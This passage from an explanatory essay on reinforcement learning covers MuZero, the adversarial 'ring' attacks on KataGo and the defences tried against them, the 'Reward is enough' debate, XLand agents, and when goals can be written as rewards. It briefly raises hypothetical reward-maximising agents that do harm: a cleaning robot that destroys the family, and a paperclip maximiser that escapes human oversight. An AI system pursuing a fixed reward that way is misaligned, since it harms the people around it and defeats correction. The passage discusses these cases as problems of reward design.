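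MuZero uses three connected functions:

s⁰ = h(past observations)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

MuZero's first function, h, turns the recent board positions or screen images into a hidden state, a block of numbers. The second, g, takes a hidden state and an imagined action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third, f, works like AlphaZero's network and gives move probabilities and a value. MuZero can therefore search several moves ahead by applying g repeatedly, without using the real game.

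To train the model, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game and feeds the model the five actions that followed. It then adjusts all three functions together to bring the predicted reward at each step closer to the real reward, the predicted probabilities closer to those from the search, and the predicted value closer to the later outcome.

This training doesn't require the hidden state to resemble the board. Earlier world models were often trained to predict the whole next image, and used much of their capacity on details that didn't matter to the agent. MuZero's model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the reward, the value or the choice of action, such as background scenery in a video game. The drawback is that a person can't read a predicted position directly from the hidden state.

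MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, though its network did less computation for each position. Each board game took a million training updates, with 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for training. MuZero's model was trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, but in Go it still matched AlphaZero's perfect simulator when both had ten seconds.

Planning helped less on Atari, where scores stopped rising at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was less accurate. MuZero's median score across the 57 games was about 20 times the human level, but it scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where sparse rewards had also caused DQN to fail.

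MuZero planned without the rules, but its learning still depended on them. It trained on real games run by a program that applied the rules and identified the legal moves in the current position and the winner.

### Why board games suited the method

All these systems had a perfect simulator, at least for generating their training games. A move in a Go program has the same effect as in a real game, so what the agent learns still applies when it plays a new opponent on a physical board.

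The reward was also unambiguous, though the designers had to choose the rules with some care. Human players stop a game of Go once they agree who owns each part of the board, and traditional scoring is not well defined if the borders are still unsettled. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version made for computers that gives every final position a score.

The third advantage was nearly unlimited repetition at no risk. A person who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play the 44 million that AlphaZero played in nine hours. Self-play also supplied an opponent of the right strength at every stage. A beginner that always faced a champion would lose every game and learn little from the results.

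Few activities outside games offer all of this. Formal mathematics comes close because a computer can check a proof, and DeepMind's AlphaProof later applied the method to it. Some DeepMind researchers also drew a much broader conclusion about reward and intelligence.

These conditions are not always enough, even in games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, had a simulator, a clear winner and as many matches as its designers could run. But StarCraft players command many units at once and see only part of the map, and an agent that starts with random commands is unlikely to find a workable strategy. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games, then improved it through RL in a league of competing agents.

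### Weak opponents that beat KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play, like AlphaZero, with some additions such as hand-made input features. With enough search, it is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that beat it almost every time.

They trained their program, the adversary, with a variant of AlphaZero's method. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not inspect the network's weights. Since an untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, they started training against early versions of KataGo and moved to later ones as the adversary improved.

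The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the Tromp-Taylor scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, then trained another adversary.

The second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It leads KataGo to build a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, slowly surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a search setting that made KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

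The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would easily beat the adversary, as in rock, paper, scissors. A rating such as Elo cannot describe this cycle because it ranks all players on a single scale.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time, without help from a computer. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

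More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it used ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour even on expensive home hardware. People have also used the ring attack to beat several other leading programs. Wang and colleagues cite a separate team that attacked a copy of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 simulations.

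### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings, which soon stopped the original adversary from winning. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that further training could produce new adversaries that won. One beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 simulations per move and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*. Another, which used a larger ring, beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games even at 65,536 simulations.

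A different adversary exploited a rule against repeating earlier positions, without needing a ring. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and the rule then prevented it from taking one back. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 simulations, a setting at which KataGo is still superhuman, but it worked less well against longer searches.

Tseng and colleagues next spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had made attacks considerably harder.

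KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might evaluate small groups correctly but fail on a ring that stretches across the board. For their last defence, the researchers tested this possible cause by training a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. An adversary beat the new program in 78% of games.

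That leaves self-play as a likely cause, though Tseng and colleagues could not rule out a problem with deep learning more generally. In self-play, both sides have the same weaknesses. If neither side can attack a ring effectively, the games contain few examples of a ring being captured, so even millions more games may not correct the network's estimate. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but these programs fall well short of that.

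In *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the first attacks, one contributor asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could fix, or many errors that would keep yielding new exploits. The defence experiments suggest the second, since each repaired program lost to a slightly different ring. The rings look much alike to a human player, and a novice who has heard of the trick can defend against all of them.

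KataGo is superhuman in that it would beat any professional in a normal game, but it still makes some mistakes that a human would avoid. Self-play left this weakness even in a game with fixed rules and a narrow choice of moves. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or against a varied population of opponents like AlphaStar's league. In their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence.

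## The 2021 hypothesis that reward is enough for intelligence

AlphaZero received a reward only for the result of a game, yet it learned openings, tactics and endgames. Earlier Go researchers had treated these as separate problems, each with its own method, and struggled to combine the results. In *Reward is enough* (May 2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all DeepMind employees at the time, proposed that intelligence as a whole might likewise come from maximising a reward.

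In "Reward is enough", Silver and colleagues proposed to explain intelligence by understanding abilities such as perception, memory and language as ways of maximising reward. This reward-is-enough hypothesis applies to any agent, however the agent acquired its abilities. They also conjectured that a powerful RL agent in a complex environment would acquire these abilities by trial and error, which would be a route to AGI. The hypothesis could be true even if the conjecture were false, for instance if trial and error were always too slow. Both differ from the reward hypothesis, which is that rewards can express every goal.

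### The argument

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them and remember where they are. It may also need to bluff to stop other animals stealing them. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need to tell dirty plates from clean ones and follow conversation well enough to predict the next mess. It might also have to persuade young children to make less mess. Neither has a separate goal of remembering things or understanding language.

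In outline, the argument runs:

1. The natural world, and presumably the future environments of machines, are so complex that an agent needs many different abilities to earn a high reward.
2. An agent that maximises its reward in such an environment must therefore have those abilities.
3. This holds for many different rewards, including very simple ones.
4. So one can understand the abilities as serving reward, without a special goal for each (the hypothesis).
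5. An agent that keeps improving its reward by trial and error will eventually acquire every ability that its environment repeatedly requires.
6. So a powerful enough RL agent in a rich environment would become generally intelligent (the conjecture).

The usual alternative is to give each ability its own objective, such as labelling photographs correctly for perception. Silver and colleagues think a single reward explains more. Telling crocodiles from logs is an example of what perception does, but the reward explains that an animal needs perception to avoid being eaten. A single reward also explains how the abilities fit together, since the agent uses all of them to maximise it.

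### Language, other agents and general intelligence

Language is a harder case. Silver and colleagues accepted that predicting text had brought progress on grammar, summaries and dialogue, but doubted that it would be enough for language in its full richness. They treated speaking as one more kind of action, which people use to get things done. A salesperson learns what to say to sell more, a miner needs to talk about the stability of rock, and a farmer needs to talk about soil. An agent that understands a shout of "danger" avoids harm, one that can say "fetch" gets a dog to bring it something, and one that can negotiate gets more food. These examples show why language would be useful to an agent that had it, but they show less about how an agent with no words would learn it by trial and error, as the conjecture requires.

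Researchers often describe social intelligence as a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Silver and colleagues instead treat other agents as part of the environment, so an agent learns to predict and influence them. This can earn more reward than an equilibrium strategy because the agent can exploit other players' mistakes, as the adversary that beat KataGo did. If the other agents also adapt, the agent may have to bluff, hide information or act partly at random.

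In TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists*, an article on the first reactions to the paper, the philosopher Patricia Churchland called it a milestone but thought it gave too little weight to attachment, which leads mammals and birds to put themselves in great danger to protect their young. She suggested that the reward should cover "me-and-mine", and expected the hypothesis to absorb this change easily. It probably can, but if its defenders may add a new motive to the reward whenever a behaviour requires one, the hypothesis will fit anything an animal does.

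Legg and Hutter scored an agent's general intelligence across infinitely many environments, but Silver and colleagues need only one, provided it is rich enough. A fruit-eating animal finds a new tree every day and may face an injury, a drought or an invasive species, so a single life contains many different problems. An artificial agent whose only goal was to keep its battery charged might need an equally wide range of skills.

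### Whether the choice of reward matters

Silver and colleagues conclude that intelligence may be quite robust to the choice of reward, whereas many people assume that only a carefully designed reward could produce general intelligence. Their example is an agent that gets a reward of +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, the agent may need to recognise pebbles, travel to beaches and understand how tides move stones. It could collect even more by persuading people to help, quarrying rock to shape new pebbles, inventing machines for the job, or founding a pebble-collecting corporation.

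The example works because more pebbles always bring more reward. An agent that got +1 for every minute it held at least one pebble would need to do little more than pick one up and keep hold of it. The claim is also about which abilities appear, not how the agent uses them. A pebble collector and a kitchen robot could be equally clever and behave quite differently, and a single fixed reward may lead either to do harm.

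The choice of reward has mattered a good deal for the agents researchers have built. Agent57, for example, needed an extra reward for novelty. No Atari agent described so far has succeeded on every game with the score alone, though Silver and colleagues could reply that a better learner would.

### Why prediction and imitation would fall short

The paper also considers whether prediction, imitation or offline learning could be enough for intelligence. A system that only predicts its observations, however accurately, has no basis for choosing an action. Imitating people supplies actions, but it does not equip an agent for non-human goals in non-human environments, and it may never go beyond what people already do. Learning offline from a fixed set of recorded data has a similar limit, since recordings of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent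 that acts for itself can check the knowledge that matters most at the moment and find behaviour that is not in the data.

The point about prediction is correct but narrow, because a simple rule for choosing actions can turn a predictor into an agent, for example by having it do whatever it predicts an expert would do next. The limit on offline data is a matter of degree, as Silver and colleagues more or less accept when they say that an agent can generalise from recorded solutions, but only imperfectly. Their best evidence is that AlphaGo Zero overtook the network trained to imitate experts, though Go suits self-play unusually well.

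### Is the hypothesis a tautology?

Any behaviour maximises some reward. An agent that walks in circles maximises a reward of 1 for each step that continues the circle, and a stone maximises a reward for lying still. If the hypothesis meant only this, it would be trivially true.

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can produce any behaviour, such as speaking in grammatical sentences, by rewarding it directly. They claim that abilities also appear when nobody rewards them directly, as by-products of pursuing practical goals such as finding food.

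This is a good answer to the simple charge. Whether a hungry squirrel needs to remember places depends on facts about squirrels and winters, and if nuts never ran out, it would not need to store any. But the hypothesis is still very hard to refute. If an agent became excellent at earning reward and never developed language, a defender could say its environment was not rich enough, and the paper gives no independent measure of richness. The phrase "can be understood as" is also weaker than a claim about causes.

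The data scientist Herbert Roitblat thinks the argument is circular. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, he points out that Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then use reward to explain intelligence. He compares them to the Molière character who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He also borrows an example from the biologists Gould and Lewontin. The triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice are so finely decorated that they look designed for the decoration, but they are a by-product of building with arches. An ability might likewise be a by-product that serves no reward.

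The charge of circularity holds for the word "intelligence", as it did for Legg and Hutter's equation, but not for the individual abilities, because no definition of hunger mentions memory or bluffing. The point about leftovers is more damaging, because Silver and colleagues explain each ability plausibly after the fact but offer no way to distinguish an ability that serves the reward from one that merely accompanies it. With artificial agents, at least, an experimenter could change the environment so that the ability no longer increased reward and see whether it still developed.

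### What the environment and the agent contribute

In an empty room with ten pebbles, the pebble collector will learn a short route around the room. The reward is the same, but the agent no longer needs to understand tides, build machines or set up a corporation. The abilities an agent develops therefore depend mainly on its environment, and the reward gives it a reason to use them.

Silver and colleagues would accept most of this, since their first premise is about environments. But they hold that the details of the environment don't matter much, and note that a human brain acquires sophisticated abilities whatever culture it grows up in. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because every human culture is full of people who talk, teach and look after children, and a baby starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. The dispute is about how well an agent would do without any of this.

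Precup has since put more emphasis on the environment. On the title slide of her 2025 lecture on the paper by Silver and colleagues, she suggests "Interaction + Goals are enough" as "maybe better". On another slide, she writes that the natural world is rich enough for reward to be enough, but that most environments in RL research are "definitely NOT rich enough". Her proposed wording is an improvement because an agent can only interact with something that responds.

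The game and its score can't explain why Agent57 succeeded at Montezuma's Revenge and DQN failed, because they were the same for both agents. *Reward is enough* deliberately says little about how an agent works inside. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), two of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that the whole field concentrates on modelling environments and neglects agents. They also object to treating learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution to its task, and prefer to think of it as continual adaptation.

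### No guarantee of efficiency

The conjecture depends on a good enough learner, and Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience such a learner would need. They acknowledge that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Roitblat told TechTalks that trial and error might be enough with unlimited time, but that the same is true of an infinite number of monkeys at typewriters.

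Unlike a monkey, which learns nothing from typing half a sentence of Shakespeare, an RL agent learns from partial success. The comparison still holds when rewards are so rare that the agent never has a partial success.

The vagueness of the word "powerful" is a bigger problem than the missing guarantee. People learn without a guarantee, and no learner could do well in every conceivable environment. For Silver and colleagues, a good agent is one that does well at maximising reward, perhaps with undiscovered algorithms. If "powerful" means only that, the conjecture is that an agent able to earn high reward where this takes intelligence will be intelligent, which adds nothing to the hypothesis. To be a real prediction, it needs a limit on experience or computing power, such as a human lifetime of practice, and the paper sets none.

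Silver and colleagues explain why an agent might learn more from one number per step than it seems. The agent can learn to estimate values, predict what it will observe next, and watch what others do. These aids make the conjecture more plausible. They also reintroduce prediction and a form of imitation as means to reward, so a system that learned mostly by those methods could still count as evidence for the conjecture.

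### Can reward produce anything new?

Roitblat's other main objection is that rewards can select among the alternatives an agent already has, but cannot create new ones. A mouse in a cave does not learn to fly like a bat. AlphaZero could not stack the stones in piles or throw the board on the floor, because its designers had given it only legal moves. They had also supplied the tree search and the idea of taking turns. Roitblat holds that general intelligence consists largely of working out how to represent a problem, and that people still do this work.

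The best reply is that a few simple actions can combine into an enormous number of behaviours. AlphaGo Zero could only place a stone or pass, yet it found corner sequences that professionals had not known. Exploration produces the variety, as mutation does in evolution. A reader commenting on Roitblat's article adds that survival and reproduction, which are themselves rewards, shaped the mechanisms that animals are born with. Silver and colleagues also do not claim that every agent starts from nothing, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn anything. Roitblat is still right that people decided how to represent the game for AlphaZero, and that its victories are not evidence that an agent could have done so itself.

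Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, makes a related argument about invention. An AI researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, he takes his example from sending a message over a noisy line. The simplest protection is to send it several times. Each extra copy makes an error less likely but costs more, so the benefit of sending N copies is roughly

R(N) = −αf^N − βN

where f is the chance of an error in one copy, α the cost of a failed message and β the cost of a copy. With f = 0.1, α = 1,000 and β = 10, the total is −110 for one copy, −30 for two and −31 for three, so two is best. Engineers found something much better, the block code, which adds a short summary of the data that a receiver can use to repair errors. Glukhov argues that no amount of adjusting N would ever lead to it. He calls the first process optimisation and the second invention, and thinks reward can only drive the first.

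He is right about N, but only because this search can't change anything else. A search over all ways of encoding a message would include block codes, and a reward for accurate transmission that uses few resources would favour them. Finding one might take far too long, which is the problem of efficiency again. DiscoRL, the learning rule found by a computer, is a modest counterexample.

### The robot that removes the mess

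Silver and colleagues say that a robot which maximises cleanliness must develop perception, language and social skill. Glukhov replies that it could instead destroy everything that makes a mess, including the dishes, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a designer has to add rules about what the robot must not do, and revise them when a new pet or child joins the household. The robot cannot safely learn these rules by breaking them. So its good behaviour comes partly from the designer's intelligence.

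Glukhov's example fails as an objection to the hypothesis, because a robot that got rid of an entire family would need perception, planning and probably some social intelligence. It would be dangerous but not stupid. He does show that "must" in the original example is too strong, since maximum cleanliness does not require the abilities listed there. He also shows that a useful robot needs more than a reward for cleanliness.

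His examples from economics test the hypothesis on people. A typical innovator can expect to gain little or nothing, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society, and many criminals would earn more over a lifetime from honest work. If people only maximised income, there should be fewer of both. Defending the hypothesis by saying that innovators also value a sense of calling makes it a tautology again, because a reward can be added to fit any behaviour. A better defence is that the hypothesis is about where abilities come from and does not require every decision to be the best one. For example, hunger is still the reason a squirrel has a memory, even if the squirrel forgets half its nuts.

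### XLand

The nearest thing to a direct test of the hypothesis is XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that DeepMind presented in July 2021. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) aimed to train one agent to play games it had never practised, which neither DQN nor AlphaZero could do. Each XLand task combines a landscape with movable objects, a goal for each player, and other players who may help or compete. The goals use simple relations, such as "hold the yellow sphere" or "see the opponent", and allow more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. At each of 900 steps, over two minutes, the agent gets a reward of 1 if its goal is met and 0 otherwise. It sees the scene from its own position and a description of its goal, but not its reward, so it has to work out from the image whether it has succeeded.

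An automatic system gave each agent tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for its current ability. Training ran for five generations without any human play, and each new generation began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), every agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks.

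The researchers then tried the final agent on 11,746 new tasks. It earned some reward on about 95% of them, though one successful step out of 900 was enough to count. The rest were impossible even for a person. On 42 further tasks written by people, including hide and seek and capture the flag, which it had never played, the agent averaged 585 out of 900. In one task, it had to reach a higher floor without a ramp, a situation that could not occur in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. DeepMind cautioned that such behaviours often looked accidental, though they occurred consistently.

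The agent failed at other tasks. It fell into a chasm and stayed there, since no training world had contained a place without an exit. It couldn't build several ramps in a row. It also failed to lead another player who was following it to a particular floor, but learned to do this after 30 minutes of extra training. On a selection of the hand-written tasks, the same amount of training raised its score from 39% to 77% of the maximum, while a new agent reached only about 9%.

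Nobody had rewarded the agents for using ramps or experimenting, so these results support the idea that simple rewards can produce abilities that designers did not ask for. But Stooke and colleagues report that plain RL on a fixed mix of tasks did not succeed. They also had to change the reward for the first two generations, because an agent that is already receiving reward explores too little, since any change might end the reward. They therefore rewarded the early agents for alternately reaching a goal and undoing it. Without this and the automatic choice of tasks, the agents learned nothing meaningful. XLand also differs from the situation in *Reward is enough*, because its agents received a new goal with each task, while the squirrel pursues one reward through one continuous life.

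### An agent that adapts within minutes

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team described a successor, AdA, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The team added rules to XLand that change the objects. When a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, for example, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. Some rules were hidden, so the agent had to discover them. During training it had up to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and kept its memory from one attempt to the next. Reward had in effect trained the agent to learn, since its network weights stayed fixed in the tests and any improvement between attempts came from what it remembered.

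The new rules allowed more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the team drew on a pool of 25 billion. With more attempts, AdA improved on over 80% of the new test tasks. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players reported a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores.

Variety in the training tasks again made a large difference. Agents trained on the 25 billion tasks did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the gain was greater for larger networks. Choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability also worked much better than choosing them at random. Both results fit the premise that an agent acquires the abilities its environment repeatedly requires. AdA's failure at a task called Spacer Tool, which people could do, fits it too. The task requires the player to use one object to move another, and the team noted that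 such situations were extremely rare in XLand.

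## Whether every goal can be written as a reward

The pebble collector and the kitchen robot both start from a reward that somebody has written down. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, is that everything people mean by goals and purposes is "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. If that is right, somebody could write down a reward for any goal.

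The reward-is-enough hypothesis is about which abilities an agent gains by pursuing a reward, while the reward hypothesis is only about which goals a reward can express. Either could be true without the other. For example, an agent might become intelligent by collecting pebbles even if no reward could capture justice. There might also be a perfect reward for justice that is of little use because no agent could learn from it.

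Reward in this sense differs from pleasure. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports a 2023 discussion in which Sutton and the DeepMind philosopher Julia Haas distinguished the two. An athlete, for example, may endure pain in training to reach a later goal.

### Two rooms and two buttons

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises reward. Alice has to translate her task into a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, and two of them, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, also co-wrote *Reward is enough* that year.

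If Alice wants Bob to follow one particular policy, she can give him a reward of 1 whenever he does what it prescribes and 0 otherwise. But then she has to know the right action in every situation, which leaves Bob nothing to work out. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider this version of the question rather trivial. They want a reward to rank the imperfect policies correctly too, because a learner in a complex environment will rarely find the best one.

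The difficulty begins when several policies are acceptable. Suppose Bob walks back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and Alice wants him to press red in one and blue in the other. Let a and b be the rewards for red and blue in the first room, and c and d the corresponding rewards in the second.

| Bob's policy | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Red, then blue | Yes | a + d |
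| Blue, then red | Yes | b + c |
| Red in both rooms | No | a + c |
| Blue in both rooms | No | b + d |

The rewards for the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones. Alice therefore cannot choose numbers that make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones. If she sets a and d to 1 and the others to 0, red-then-blue earns 2, but blue-then-red earns 0, which is less than the 1 Bob gets for pressing the same colour twice. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor.

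Memory helps, because if Bob can observe which button he pressed last, Alice can give him a reward of 1 for each change of colour. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general device called a reward machine, which keeps just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into an ordinary one. In its mining example, an agent that reaches the market receives a reward of 1 if it collected gold on the way and 1.1 if it collected platinum.

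Tasks like Alice's are not rare. Another is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where Bob observes only his position. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, 200 sets per condition. Under nearly all the conditions, some sets had no suitable reward.

### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and two DeepMind researchers, David Abel and Will Dabney, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Since a policy's results may depend on chance, the preferences also cover lotteries, such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another. A Markov reward can match these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. The first four are the axioms John von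 Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to show when a person's choices amount to maximising the average of a number called utility.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or regards them as equally good. A judge may be unable to say whether a just sentence or a merciful one is better, and yet not regard them as equal. If they were equal, a slight improvement to the just sentence would make it the better one, but the judge may still be undecided after the improvement. A reward gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so an agent with a reward will act as if the two sentences could be ranked.

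Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A person who breaks this rule has probably made a mistake, but a group can break it even when every member follows it. Suppose three people rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses a cycle with these two-to-one majorities to show that no single-number reward can fit all three comparisons.

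Independence says that a part shared by two lotteries should not affect which one a person prefers. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. The economist Maurice Allais pointed out in 1953 that many people break this rule when the stakes are high. They choose a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million, even though this second pair of options is just the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each.

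A limit on an average also breaks independence. Suppose a factory must maximise profit while keeping its average emissions at or below 10. A clean process earns 5 and emits 10, and a dirty one earns 8 and emits 15, so the factory must prefer the clean one. If a coin flip closes the factory on half of all days, with no profit and no emissions, the dirty process's emissions average 7.5. That is within the limit, so the dirty process becomes the better choice because it earns more. Bowling and colleagues prove the general point with a similar example.

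Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. If a goal puts safety before everything else, no such lottery exists. A taxi that earns 1 for arriving on time and loses a million for a fatal accident will accept any extra accident risk below one in a million to arrive on time. A larger penalty lowers that threshold, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

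Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that such a goal needs two numbers in order of priority. The agent compares the probability of an accident first and uses the ordinary reward only to break ties. The drawback is that a taxi with these priorities would stay in the garage if driving added any risk at all. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priorities suit only goals that allow no trade-off, that such goals may be uncommon, and that a single number may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

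### The temporal condition and its equation

The fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, is new. Adding the same step t to the start of any two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on the step but not on the histories.

Alice's task breaks this condition. She has no reason to prefer either colour in the second room on its own, but she prefers blue there if Bob has just pressed red in the first room, and red if he has just pressed blue. Multiplying by γ(t) can shrink a preference but cannot turn indifference into one.

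When a goal meets all five conditions, every history has a utility u such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t·h is the history that starts with step t and continues with h, and r(t) is the reward for that step. The proof starts by giving the empty history a utility of 0 and defining r(t) as the utility of step t alone. The difference in utility between h and the empty history is then u(h). Putting t in front of both makes the difference u(t·h) − r(t). By the fifth condition, the second difference is γ(t) times the first, so u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

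With γ(t) fixed at 0.9, the equation gives the values in the fork-and-vault example. It differs from the usual return only in that the discount can change from step to step, so setting γ(t) to 0 can mark the end of an episode.

A goal that meets only the first four conditions can still be written as a reward, the change in utility at each step, but calculating that reward may require the whole history. A defender of the reward hypothesis can therefore answer the button example by giving the agent a memory, but this does not answer the examples of the judge and the taxi that puts safety first.

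Some risk-averse preferences, such as those Allais described, break independence, while others can be written as a reward if the agent has memory. Skalse and Abate take an agent that should prefer a reliable 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. For a single choice, the designer could count the 11 as 9, which lowers the gamble's average to 4.5. Over a long sequence of choices, though, the right amount of caution depends on what the agent has already earned. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance first gives the agent 0 or 1, and then the agent itself chooses 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the opposite of what it got, so that the total is always 1, but to do this it must remember the first result.

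Decades of psychology experiments have shown that people often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that their theorem concerns how someone states a goal, not how well anyone pursues it. That reply is fair when people make plain errors, but it is less convincing for the judge, who has made no error.

### One number or several

Most practical goals have several parts. Silver and colleagues accepted this in *Reward is enough*, but wrote that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and different attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a single reward is itself the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry.

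They also point out that a weighted sum cannot select every compromise. Suppose a taxi can drive in three ways, with scores out of 10 for speed and comfort:

| Driving style | Speed | Comfort | Equal weights | 70% speed, 30% comfort | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Gentle | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Many passengers would choose the moderate ride, but it doesn't rank first under any weighting. Its weighted score is always 4, while at least one of the extremes always scores 5 or more. If the moderate ride scored 6 on both counts, it would rank first under equal weights. The problem arises only for compromises that fall below the straight line between the extremes.

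But the last column is also a single number, and it does select the moderate ride. The taxi would have to record the whole trip and receive the lower score as its reward at the end. So the reply that weighted combinations are enough is wrong, but this example does not show that a single number can never be enough. The example also assumes that each trip matters separately. A taxi that drove fast on half its trips and gently on the other half would average 5 on both scores, which is higher than the moderate ride, but no passenger would get a moderate ride. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if a Markov reward can express a goal that ranks policies by their average scores, a linear weighting of those scores can express it too.

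Vamplew and colleagues object partly that combining rewards into a single total loses information. A total of 8 could mean 4 for speed and 4 for comfort, or 8 for speed and 0 for comfort. If the passenger starts to feel sick and comfort matters more, an agent that has only observed the total must learn again, while one that estimates speed and comfort separately can reweight them at once. Agent57 is a partial precedent because it used separate networks for the game's reward and the novelty bonus, though it maximised their sum.

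Vamplew and colleagues' argument from biology is weaker. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, whose relative importance changes with the situation, and they take this as evidence against a single reward. But a single reward can depend on the state of the body, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal.

Their safety argument starts with the pebble collector, which they compare to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They propose that agents keep their objectives separate so that people can inspect the trade-offs and change them after something goes wrong. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, and the control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. With a separate estimate for each objective, the system could detect that it was uncertain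 about the trade-off and call a person or shut down.

These are good engineering reasons for separate objectives, but they don't show that the goal can't be written as a reward. Separate objectives also wouldn't help if the designers had forgotten about animals, because the system would then have no estimate of animal safety to use. Vamplew and colleagues concede that human oversight may fail against a superintelligent machine.

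### Doubts among DeepMind's theorists

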